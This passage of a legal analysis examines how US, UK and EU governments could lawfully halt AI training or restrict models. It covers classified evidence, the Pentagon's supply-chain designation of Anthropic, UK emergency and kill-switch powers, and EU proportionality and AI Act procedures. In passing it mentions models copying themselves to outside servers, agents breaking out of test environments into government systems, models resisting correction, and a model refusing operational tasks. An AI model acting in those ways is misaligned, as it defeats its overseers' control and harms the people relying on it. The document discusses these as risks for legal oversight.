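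A halt to training has a weaker connection to speech than a ban on release does. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop where prostitution took place, because the closure had nothing to do with books. But the Court has struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use, so a developer could argue that the government must not restrict speech by restricting what is needed to produce it.

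Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but proposes that any licensing scheme for them include free-speech protections anyway. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which struck down a state's film censorship system, shows what such protections can require. The censor must decide within a short fixed time, and to stop a film, the censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. The court must then rule promptly. Applied to a model release, these rules would require the government to start the lawsuit. They would delay officials by a few days, but that seems a small drawback if the scheme could then survive a later ruling that weights are speech.

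A company can also win on free speech grounds without showing that its model is speech. Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Officials who insult a developer in public before ordering it to stop would give its lawyers evidence of retaliation.

### A stop order based only on a trend

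Suppose the commerce secretary orders a developer in Texas to halt a training run for thirty days. The file contains OpenAI's loss data and METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, but no test results for the new model and no report of an incident.

Under the laws in force in December 2026, a court would probably strike down an emergency order on domestic AI training because no statute clearly covers such training. The quality of the data supporting the order would not change that result.

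Suppose Congress has passed a law allowing a halt when the secretary finds "an unacceptable risk to national security". If he offers a hearing within five days, he has a fair chance of defeating a due process claim under *Hodel*, although the company will argue that the trend built slowly enough to allow a hearing before the halt. A judge might well decide that a possible catastrophe outweighs thirty days of idle chips and refuse an injunction. The compensation claim would be weak because the halt is short, and the speech claim because the secretary's reason has nothing to do with ideas.

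The order is most likely to fail on the evidence. Neither measurement is about this developer or shows that its model is dangerous. The government could cite the DJI case, where the court inferred a fact about one company from a report about companies of its kind. But that report described the benefits such companies received, whereas nobody has established what a given rate of AI progress leads to. The secretary would also have to explain why he did not simply require tests while training continued.

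The government's best answer is for the secretary to cite the trend only as evidence that earlier safety tests go out of date within months, and to say that officials need thirty days to test the new model before it becomes more capable. The data support that narrower finding much better, and the length of the order matches the reason for it. He would still have to show that this developer was progressing too fast for testing to keep up, and that testing a partly trained model required stopping the training run. The case would be stronger if he applied the same rule to every developer at that stage, though such a broad order would invite an objection under the major questions doctrine.

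## Acting on classified evidence

When officials base an order on intelligence, they often give the company an unclassified summary, or nothing, and show the rest to a judge in private, so the company cannot answer it. Lawyers call this private review *ex parte* because only one side takes part. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act expressly allows it, so an order against a foreign buyer of AI services could rest on evidence the buyer never sees.

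When a developer cannot see the classified evidence against it, the judge has to test that evidence without help from the people most likely to spot a mistake. Suppose a secret report says that an unidentified account copied part of a model's weights, and officials order the developer to take the model offline. The developer might recognise the account as one its own security team was using in a drill, but a judge reading only the report would have no way to find that out.

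### Wind farms, phones and TikTok

The leading American case on what evidence a company may see concerned wind farms. In 2012 Ralls, a Chinese-owned American company, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near Navy training airspace. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that checks foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop building. President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. Ralls had given the committee a presentation and answered its questions, but nobody had told the company what evidence it needed to rebut.

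The Defense Production Act, which governs these reviews, bars courts from reviewing the president's decision. Ralls could still challenge the procedure under the Constitution, according to Crowell & Moring's *Appeals Court Finds Foreign Investor Due More Process Than CFIUS Provided* (2014). The appeals court held that the government had deprived Ralls of property without due process. The judges said Ralls should get the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond, according to Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments, et al* (2014). The classified evidence stayed secret, and the judges did not decide whether the wind farms were dangerous. Even this limited right was a change, because the government had typically shared nothing about its reasons, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. Ralls and the government settled in 2015.

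In January 2021 the Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi and the mapping company Luokung as Chinese military companies, which would have stopped Americans from buying their shares. The companies could read the Pentagon's reasons, which were weak. For Xiaomi, it relied on the company's investments in 5G and AI and on an award that its founder, Lei Jun, had received as an "outstanding builder" of Chinese socialism. Judge Rudolph Contreras noted that more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the same award. With no classified evidence to save either listing, he suspended Xiaomi's in March and Luokung's in May because the Pentagon lacked substantial evidence that either company was affiliated with the Chinese military.

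The government offered judges much more secret material in *TikTok v. Garland*, when it defended the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. It submitted declarations from intelligence and law-enforcement officials and blacked out long passages in TikTok's copies. The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024 and the Supreme Court upheld it a month later, but both courts said they had relied only on the public record. Justice Gorsuch welcomed that choice in a separate opinion, writing that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns".

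The public record was enough because the TikTok law rested on what China could do. Officials admitted they had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw. They could still show that the app collected data on some 170 million Americans and that Chinese law obliges companies to help the state's intelligence services. An official worried about a frontier model could similarly try to rely on published test results. But Congress itself made the judgement about TikTok, after holding hearings, and courts might demand more from an official acting alone.

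### The designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The Pentagon's main power to exclude a risky supplier, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, suits cases built on intelligence. Congress enacted it for fear that hostile states would slip sabotaged parts into military computer systems. The trigger is a risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. The defence secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress. The secretary does not have to warn the supplier and may limit what the Pentagon discloses, which makes sense if the supplier is a front for a foreign spy agency.

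Hegseth used it against Anthropic, an American company that his own department had granted a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. On 26 February 2026 Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's contract terms. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He signed the formal papers on 3 March, under section 3252 and a separate procurement law of 2018. Letters reached Anthropic the next day without the supporting documents. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company received the determination under the 2018 law on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

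Emil Michael, the Pentagon's contract negotiator, gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that the risk had grown as the talks went on. He said Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an "approval role" in military operations, become hostile in the press, and questioned the use of Claude during an active operation. He also warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, which Anthropic later showed it could not do, and that Claude might contain back doors.

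Anthropic answered each point. The "approval role" was an offer, made at a December meeting, to consider exceptions to its two restrictions if the Pentagon called. The questioning was one executive's remark to a software vendor, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. As for back doors, the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each model before installing it. The company argued that the government's real purpose was to punish it for speaking out.

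The government replied that the issue was trust. It argued that a supplier that put its own moral judgement above the customer's might quietly alter a future model, and that testers might not notice. It also argued that courts should defer to the Pentagon's predictions about such risks.

In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the government on almost everything. She noted that the Pentagon's file recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before 2 March. On 4 March, the day after the section 3252 designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with the company. Lin struck down the designation and blocked Trump's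 wider ban, but she left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere and rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

In its 25 September ruling on the 2018 law, the D.C. Circuit saw a real danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, as Judge Gregory Katsas wrote (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the exclusion (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk.

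The two courts were partly discussing different risks. Lin rejected the idea that Anthropic could switch off an installed model from outside. The majority was also concerned that Claude might refuse a task because of how Anthropic had trained it, which could happen without anyone at the company intervening. That second concern is more plausible, but it is a reason to test a product or choose another one, and it has little to do with sabotage by an adversary.

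Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Unless the full court intervenes, the designation under the 2018 law stands, although Lin has struck down the parallel designation.

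The dispute is useful here because the government had no secrets to protect. It eventually filed its whole record on the California court's public docket and never showed that sensitive information had prevented it from giving Anthropic notice. By withholding the memorandum in March, the Pentagon only denied Anthropic the chance to correct it. On 24 March, about two weeks after Anthropic sued, Michael dropped the claim about a shutdown. Three months later, Lutnick's export-control letter again gave the company no details.

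### Special advocates and the *Kadi* judgments

In British courts, a barrister with security clearance, called a special advocate, can read secret evidence and argue for the party shut out of the hearing. Parliament created the role in 1997 for deportation cases, and the Justice and Security Act 2013 extended it to civil claims generally. The advocate can challenge weak inferences and press the judge to disclose more. But after reading the secret material, the advocate may not discuss the case with the excluded party unless the court permits it. Without that permission, the advocate could not ask the developer in the earlier example whether the account at three in the morning was its own.

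In 2009 the House of Lords ruled on control orders, which restricted where terrorism suspects could go and whom they could meet. It held that suspects must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. A company might be told less, because British courts have required less disclosure when nobody's liberty is at stake.

Sometimes secret material turns out not to affect a court's decision. The UK Supreme Court held its first closed hearing in 2013, in a case about the Treasury's sanctions on Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank. Lord Neuberger wrote afterwards that nothing in the secret judgment the justices had been asked to read could have affected their reasoning.

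The European Union's highest court took a different approach in the case of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The EU froze his assets in 2001, after the United Nations listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because nobody had told him the evidence against him. The European Commission then sent him a summary of reasons and froze his assets again.

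Under the Court's second Kadi judgment, in 2013, judges must check that at least one of the stated reasons is specific enough to answer and has a sufficiently solid factual basis. The authority has to prove that reason. It may keep evidence from the person for security reasons, but it cannot use secrecy as a ground for refusing to show the court. If it withholds the evidence from the judges too, they decide on the material they have. Kadi won because he had denied the allegations and the authorities had produced no evidence to support them. Under this approach, a statement that a model poses an "unacceptable risk" would fail unless officials gave the judges the facts behind it.

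### Keeping secrets from attackers and from the developer

Some evidence has to stay secret. If American intelligence learns from an informant that a foreign service has copied a model's weights, telling the developer when and how could expose the informant. The developer may employ thousands of people, and one of them may be the thief. Removing names doesn't fix this, because the details the company would need to check the claim are often the ones that would identify the source.

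Officials also want to keep technical evidence from attackers, who could use instructions for getting past a model's safeguards. That is a good reason to seal a court file, but the developer needs the instructions to repair the flaw. In June 2026, Amazon's researchers had themselves told Anthropic about their bypass. The government has a better argument for withholding test questions it plans to reuse, since a developer could train its next model to pass. It could still disclose the results and explain how it scored them. The same concern does not justify keeping the entire August review framework unpublished.

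Secrecy carries a risk of error and pretext, and there is evidence of both in the supply-chain case. Other secret files may be stronger than Michael's memorandum. Agencies with genuine intelligence may handle it carefully, and outsiders rarely learn of the cases in which they were right. But officials have less reason to check a file if they know that nobody outside the government will read it, and they can use secrecy to hide a bad motive.

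Officials could avoid much of this conflict by separating the allegation from its source. They could tell a developer that a foreign service copied its weights in May, so that it knows what to investigate, without revealing who said so. When even that is too sensitive, they can show the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance. The Ninth Circuit endorsed such measures in 2012, in a case brought by Al Haramain, an Islamic charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen. It held that the Treasury should have taken some step to offset its use of classified evidence, such as providing an unclassified summary or letting a cleared lawyer read it. But it also held that this failure had not changed the result, so the charity stayed on the sanctions list.

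Security clearances take too long to arrange during an emergency. Anthropic already had its facility clearance in March, so the Pentagon could probably have briefed cleared employees even if the evidence had been classified. A smaller developer might have nobody whom officials could lawfully brief. Governments that expect to act quickly against AI companies would benefit from clearing a few people at each one beforehand.

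### When the developer holds the best evidence

The developer of a frontier model usually knows more about it than the government does, but all these procedures assume that the government knows something the company does not. The developer has the training records and the failed safety tests, and it can see how its own staff use the model. Anthropic, for instance, removed most of the revealing evidence from METR's published report on its research. Developers also have reasons for secrecy, which include protecting trade secrets, not helping thieves and, less legitimately, avoiding a stop order.

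This makes it more important to hear the developer before acting, since officials are more likely to have misunderstood the technology. But it also gives officials less reason to believe what the developer tells them. In the California case, two Anthropic executives described how the Pentagon's version of Claude worked, and Lin accepted their account because the government offered nothing against it. That was reasonable in this case because the Pentagon had the models and had tested them, so it could have contradicted a false statement. An agency that had never examined a model would not be able to contradict the developer in this way.

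The D.C. Circuit majority did the opposite and counted the model's opacity against the supplier. Neither approach would work well for stop orders. If judges accept whatever the developer says about a model that nobody else has tested, the developer can win because no one is able to contradict it. Treating uncertainty as proof of risk would leave the government no incentive to learn more about the model, since it could win without doing so.

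A fairer rule would apply the logic of *Kadi* to both sides, so that neither could benefit from evidence it kept from the judge. The developer could file its trade secrets under seal. If it refused to hand over a test result, the judge could assume the result was bad, much as American courts may when a party to an ordinary lawsuit deliberately destroys or withholds evidence.

That rule has a gap, because the judge has to know that the result exists. Suppose a developer swears that its model failed in all ten attempts to copy itself to an outside server. The statement could be true of those ten even if the developer ran forty attempts and six succeeded. Officials who don't know about the other thirty can't ask for them, so they would need a law that made developers keep complete test records and let inspectors read them before any emergency began.

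## Emergency definitions and proportionality in UK and European law

British ministers could halt AI training under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 without stretching its wording, because emergency regulations made under it can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. The dispute would be about whether there was an emergency and whether a halt was proportionate to it. By contrast, the EU's AI Act expressly lets EU officials restrict the sale and supply of an AI model, but not its training.

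### A real warning and the Civil Contingencies Act

On 29 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, received a warning from the AI Security Institute (2026) that makes a good test of the Act. The institute wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham read these passages to a committee of MPs the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports.

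Burnham spoke of a "dangerous tipping point" and called for an international agreement, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Suppose he had instead used the letter to justify halting a training run at a London laboratory.

Part 2 of the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines an emergency as "an event or situation which threatens serious damage" to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens the country's security. A situation threatens human welfare only if it involves, causes or "may cause" a listed harm, such as loss of life, damage to property, or disruption of energy supplies, communications or health services. The situation can be outside the United Kingdom, so ministers could rely on what laboratories in California were doing.

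The passages Burnham read out mention "potentially significant consequences for harm" without specifying the harm. Ministers would have to specify it, perhaps by explaining how an uncontrolled model could disrupt the electricity supply. Evidence of cyberattacks would help them. Burnham told the MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. But those attacks are evidence of people misusing AI, which is a different danger from AI that improves itself beyond anyone's control.

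The emergency must also have occurred, be occurring or be "about to occur". This requirement is less strict than it looks, because the Act defines the emergency as the situation that threatens damage, not as the damage itself. If the situation is that companies are building systems they may be unable to control, it is already occurring, even if a catastrophe is years away. The US Supreme Court read "imminent and substantial endangerment" in much the same way in *Meghrig*. But climate change and antibiotic resistance would also meet this definition, and few people think ministers may deal with them by emergency regulation. A judge who wanted to avoid that result could read "situation" to mean something sudden, or could leave the definition broad and rely on the Act's two other conditions.

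One of these conditions is that a regulation must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of the emergency, and ministers have to consider whether they could use ordinary legislation instead. They would find little. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published eleven days before the institute's letter, says that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the law. But ministers would also have to show that a British halt would reduce the danger, and the committee notes that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States and China. If Google's staff in London stopped work on a model, their colleagues in California might finish it.

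The need for the regulation must also be urgent, which is probably the hardest condition for a trend to meet. Parliament can legislate very fast, and passed the Coronavirus Act in March 2020 six days after ministers introduced it. During the pandemic, ministers relied on that Act and on older public-health legislation, and never used Part 2. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then leader of the House of Commons, explained that emergency regulations would have been open to legal challenge because ministers had known about the virus early enough. Officials who had watched AI progress accelerate for months would face the same objection. Their case would be stronger if the institute had found something new, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory, and had said that a delay of even a few days would matter.

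### Who signs, who votes and who can strike it down

The King makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice. The prime minister or another senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King's order might cause serious damage. Whoever makes them must sign a statement that describes the emergency and declares that the conditions are met. The Act requires only that this person be "satisfied" that they are met, and sets no standard of proof.

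In a 1976 dispute over selective schools in Tameside, near Manchester, the House of Lords held that a minister who must be "satisfied" of something needs a proper basis in fact for it, so a sincere belief is not enough. A letter from the government's own testers would probably be a proper basis for believing that AI threatens serious damage, but a weaker basis for believing that the country could not wait a week for Parliament to act.

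The regulations could ban a specified activity, let officials confiscate property with or without compensation, and override other statutes. They could not conscript anyone, ban a strike, or impose a prison sentence longer than three months. A sentence that short would do little to deter a large AI company, so ministers would do better to let officials enter a data centre and switch off the equipment.

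Parliament has strict control over the regulations. Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. If Parliament is not sitting, it has to be recalled within days. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days. Ministers may then make new ones, but a six-month halt would need seven sets of regulations, each approved by both Houses. British emergency regulations end unless a majority votes to continue them, whereas Congress usually needs two-thirds of each house to end a declared emergency. This is a good reason to tolerate a looser trigger in Britain.

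### Investment, telecoms and the cyber bill

Several narrower British powers require less than a national emergency. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block a deal that gives someone control over a company or over an asset such as software or an algorithm. Unlike most of the emergency laws discussed so far, the Act states a standard of proof. Ministers must be satisfied "on the balance of probabilities" that the deal creates a risk to national security, and must reasonably consider their order necessary and proportionate. In July 2022 they used the Act to stop the University of Manchester licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could also use it to stop a laboratory licensing its model weights to a buyer they distrusted. But the Act does not apply when a company trains its own model, because the company is not acquiring anything.

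Ministers can also direct the telecoms regulator, Ofcom, to suspend a communications provider. Section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 requires reasonable grounds for believing this is necessary for national security or to protect the public from a threat to its safety or health. A warning about AI might well meet that test, which does not specify when the harm must occur. But the section covers companies that run networks and related facilities, and an AI developer is ordinarily just their customer. A power added in 2021 lets ministers restrict telecoms companies' use of a named supplier's products. They used it to order telecoms companies to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. They could perhaps bar telecoms companies from using a particular developer's model, but everyone else could keep using it.

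The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, would extend such powers to more of the economy. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) describe powers to demand information and impose financial penalties. The bill would also regulate data centres and let ministers direct essential services and their regulators to act against cyber threats to national security. MPs and peers have tried to add an explicit power to shut down AI.

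### The British "kill switch" proposals

Sobel (2026), in *Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, set out the most detailed of these proposals. Alex Sobel is a Labour MP, and his amendment had Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent supporters as well as Labour ones. It would let ministers shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, in an "AI security or operational emergency". They would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

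- someone or something has compromised an important computer network;
- an AI system used or deployed by a data centre caused the compromise or contributed to it;
- the compromise has a "reasonable likelihood" of leading to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

This trigger is narrower than the one in the Civil Contingencies Act. Ministers could use it only after something had gone wrong with a network, so a warning based on trends, such as the institute's letter, would not be enough. The AI system must also be available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to essential services. A model used only inside the company that developed it would therefore fall outside the definition, even if it had broken into a power company.

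The more useful part of Sobel's amendment would require data centres to prepare for a shutdown by installing the necessary equipment, giving ministers a secure way to contact them, and holding regular drills. Under existing law, a minister could make emergency regulations and then find that nobody at the data centre knew whose instructions to follow. The amendment would also require a report to Parliament within seven days. If officials had to enforce compliance themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements or award compensation.

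In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords as a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or build the same system elsewhere, according to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

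That is a strong argument against halting training in Britain alone. It is less persuasive when a model running in a British data centre is attacking British hospitals, because switching it off would at least stop that attack. Ministers seem to have been undecided. A week earlier, Howse (2026) had reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security.

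In October the government tabled a clause of its own. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run tests, and penalise those that refuse. A developer could come within the bill as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith objects that ministers introduced such a large power at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving perhaps one day to debate it. As she describes it, the clause would give ministers better evidence for an emergency order through inspection and testing, but not a new way to stop a training run.

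The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 12 October that the government was considering how the bill could protect against "loss of control risks". In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) also announced that officials were developing plans for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would go much further and prohibit the development of superintelligent systems in Britain. None of these proposals was law at the end of November 2026, when Burnham's office was still promising to pass the cyber bill.

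### When the life of the nation is under threat

Emergency regulations must be compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among 46 states that is separate from the EU. Article 15 of the Convention allows a state to suspend some of its obligations in war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The state may do so only to the extent the situation strictly requires, must notify the Council of Europe, and can never suspend certain rights, such as the ban on torture.

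The best-known test for such an emergency comes from the *Greek case* of 1969. Army officers had seized power in Greece two years earlier and suspended civil liberties, saying that they were preventing a communist takeover. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints under the Convention, set four requirements for an emergency:

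1. It must be actual or imminent.
2. Its effects must involve the whole nation.
3. It must threaten the continuance of the community's organised life.
4. It must be exceptional, so that the restrictions the Convention allows in ordinary times are plainly inadequate.

The Commission found that the officers had not shown that a communist takeover was imminent.

In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that the requirement of an imminent emergency does not force a state to wait for disaster to strike before acting. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament had allowed ministers to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely if they could not deport them. Britain was the only member state to suspend part of the European Convention on Human Rights because of al-Qaeda. The detainees argued that no attack on Britain had been imminent. The Court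 judged the danger mainly by what the authorities knew at the time, but noted that the London bombings of July 2005 had since confirmed it.

A minister worried about AI could cite that decision, but it concerned al-Qaeda, which had already killed thousands of people and declared that it wanted to kill more. The British courts had also examined secret intelligence about the threat. An official relying on trends in AI progress would be asking judges to accept a kind of danger that had never occurred. Lord Hoffmann, one of the British judges in the earlier domestic case, denied that even terrorism on that scale threatened the life of the nation, because it did not threaten the country's institutions of government. If anyone could show that an AI was going to escape all human control, that danger might meet his test more easily than a bombing would.

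The government would probably not need Article 15 to stop a training run. The main right at stake is the company's right to property, and the Convention already lets states control the use of property in the general interest. The fourth requirement in the *Greek case* therefore weighs against an emergency declaration, because an ordinary restriction would be enough. Article 15 would matter only if ministers wanted more drastic measures, such as detaining researchers without trial.

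The British government still lost the 2009 case because the Court, although it accepted that there was an emergency, held the detentions disproportionate. They applied only to foreigners, when some British citizens posed the same threat. A company fighting a stop order would likewise be wise to focus on proportionality rather than dispute that there is an emergency.

### A six-month halt under the proportionality test

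The UK Supreme Court set out the modern test of proportionality in *Bank Mellat v. HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In 2009 the Treasury had banned the whole British financial sector from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that it accused of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. Under the test, a court asks four questions about a measure that limits a fundamental right. Is the aim important enough to justify the limit? Is the measure rationally connected to that aim? Could the government have used something less intrusive without unacceptably compromising the aim? Does the measure strike a fair balance between the person's rights and the public interest?

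The bank won by five votes to four. Nobody doubted that stopping nuclear proliferation was important, but the Treasury could not explain why it had cut off this bank and left others alone, when any Iranian bank with international business might have a customer who used it to pay for nuclear equipment. Lord Reed, whose dissent contains the most quoted version of the test, thought that a measure against one bank could still hamper Iran's nuclear programme and that judges should give the Treasury more latitude. By six votes to three, the Court also held that the Treasury should have let the bank make its case before acting.

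Suppose ministers order one developer to halt a training run for six months. The run uses 60,000 chips in a British data centre. Their evidence is the institute's letter and METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed.

The developer would lose if it disputed the aim, because preventing people from losing control of a powerful technology is clearly important enough, even if the danger is uncertain.

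The developer could have a stronger argument on rational connection. If four rivals in Britain keep training similar models, ministers have the problem the Treasury had with the other banks. They would have to either justify singling out this developer, for example with a test showing that its model is ahead of the rest, or stop all five. Foreign rivals pose less difficulty, because a measure can be rational without removing the whole danger. Ministers would also have to explain what the halt is for, because six months in which nobody tests the model or improves its safeguards would only postpone the danger.

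The order is most vulnerable to the argument that less intrusive measures would work. Ministers could let the training continue and test the model every few weeks, forbid the developer from using the unfinished model for research, or require better security. They would have to show why none of these would work. If their answer is that testing takes thirty days and the model changes too fast to test during training, they have justified stopping the training for thirty days, but not for the other five months.

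The remaining question is whether the halt strikes a fair balance between the harm to the developer and the benefit to the public. At $2 per chip per hour, six months of idle chips cost about $520 million, and the developer may also lose its lead. Suppose the disaster ministers fear would cost $10 trillion. If the halt lowers its probability by 0.1 percentage points, the expected benefit is $10 billion, about 19 times the cost of the idle chips. If the halt lowers it by only 0.001 percentage points, the expected benefit is $100 million, about a fifth of that cost. Judges don't decide cases by this arithmetic, but it shows how much the outcome depends on a number that nobody can measure. They would probably ask how ministers arrived at their estimate and who had checked it.

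A court would probably reject a six-month order on this evidence, but it might well uphold a thirty-day order that applied to every developer at the same stage and set out what officials would test. The Civil Contingencies Act pushes ministers towards the shorter order because regulations made under it lapse after thirty days.

### What counts as a hypothetical risk

Under the precautionary principle in EU law, officials who are uncertain whether a risk exists, or how large it is, may take protective measures without waiting until its reality and seriousness become fully apparent. The EU treaties mention the principle only for environmental policy, but the EU's courts also apply it to public health and safety.

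The leading judgment, *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed in small doses to make animals grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass their resistance to bacteria in people, weakening related drugs that doctors needed. In December 1998 the Council of member states' ministers banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued.

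The Court of First Instance upheld the ban against Pfizer's challenge, even though nobody had proved that resistance had spread from animals to people in this way and harmed them. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had also concluded that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern. The court held that officials can act on a risk that the available scientific data adequately support, even if the data are not conclusive, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk founded on scientifically unverified conjecture. Officials must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, and they may reject the experts' conclusion only for reasons of comparable scientific weight. The Council had such reasons, including a Danish experiment on live rats that suggested resistance could pass between bacteria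 in the gut.

Applying the judgment to self-accelerating AI means separating claims that people often treat as one. METR's findings at Anthropic and the British MPs' reports of AI agents breaking out of test environments and getting into government systems rest on data. The claim that acceleration will soon produce a system nobody can control is a projection. In 1998, the step from resistant bacteria in a pig to an untreatable infection in a hospital was also unproven, but biologists understood how resistance spreads and could test part of the process in rats. AI researchers have no comparable account of how acceleration would lead to a loss of control, though they could test parts of one, such as whether models resist correction while doing research on other models.

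An assessment like the institute's would therefore carry weight under *Pfizer*, even if it admitted great uncertainty, but it would have to include the data and reasoning behind its conclusions. The Court was also reviewing a ban on only one use of a product, and doctors and vets could still use such antibiotics as medicines, so a complete halt to an AI model would be harder to defend.

### How the European Commission could restrict a model

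The precautionary principle guides how officials use their powers but does not grant any powers itself. For frontier models, the powers are in the AI Act of 2024. Its strictest rules on models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category the Act ties mainly to the computation used in training. The preamble's list of possible risks includes models copying themselves or training other models, so the drafters had something like self-accelerating progress in mind.

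The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The route to a restriction has four main steps:

| Step | Who decides | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A scientific panel of independent experts | "Reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category |
| Evaluation | The AI Office, after consulting a board of member states' representatives | A need to investigate systemic risks, or that documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying |
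| Request for safety measures | The Commission | "Serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, arising from the evaluation |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The Commission | That the measure is "necessary and appropriate" |

The AI Office can begin an evaluation on its own initiative, so an alert from the panel is helpful but not essential. For the evaluation, the Office can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts. A well-argued warning based on trends can meet the panel's threshold for an alert if it concerns a particular model. Industry-wide trends alone would not be enough, because the risk has to be concrete and identifiable.

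The Commission needs a serious and substantiated concern before it may ask for safety measures, but the Act sets no such condition for a recall, which is far harsher. A developer would argue that the Commission must meet at least the same standard for a recall. EU judges would probably agree, since *Pfizer* and the general principle of proportionality apply regardless of the Act's wording.

The Commission can also enforce its request with a fine of up to 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the limit would be €1.2 billion. The Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but in urgent cases it can act first and hear the company afterwards. The developer can challenge the decision before the EU's General Court, but the decision stays in force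 unless the court suspends it.

All of this concerns models on the European market. The Commission may "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", but none of these measures stops a training run. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to the preamble, a model its developer uses only for internal processes generally does not count as being on the market, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A laboratory that uses an unreleased model to do most of its research could argue that the research is internal. The Commission could answer that the research is essential to the models the laboratory sells, though that would be a strained reading of the text.

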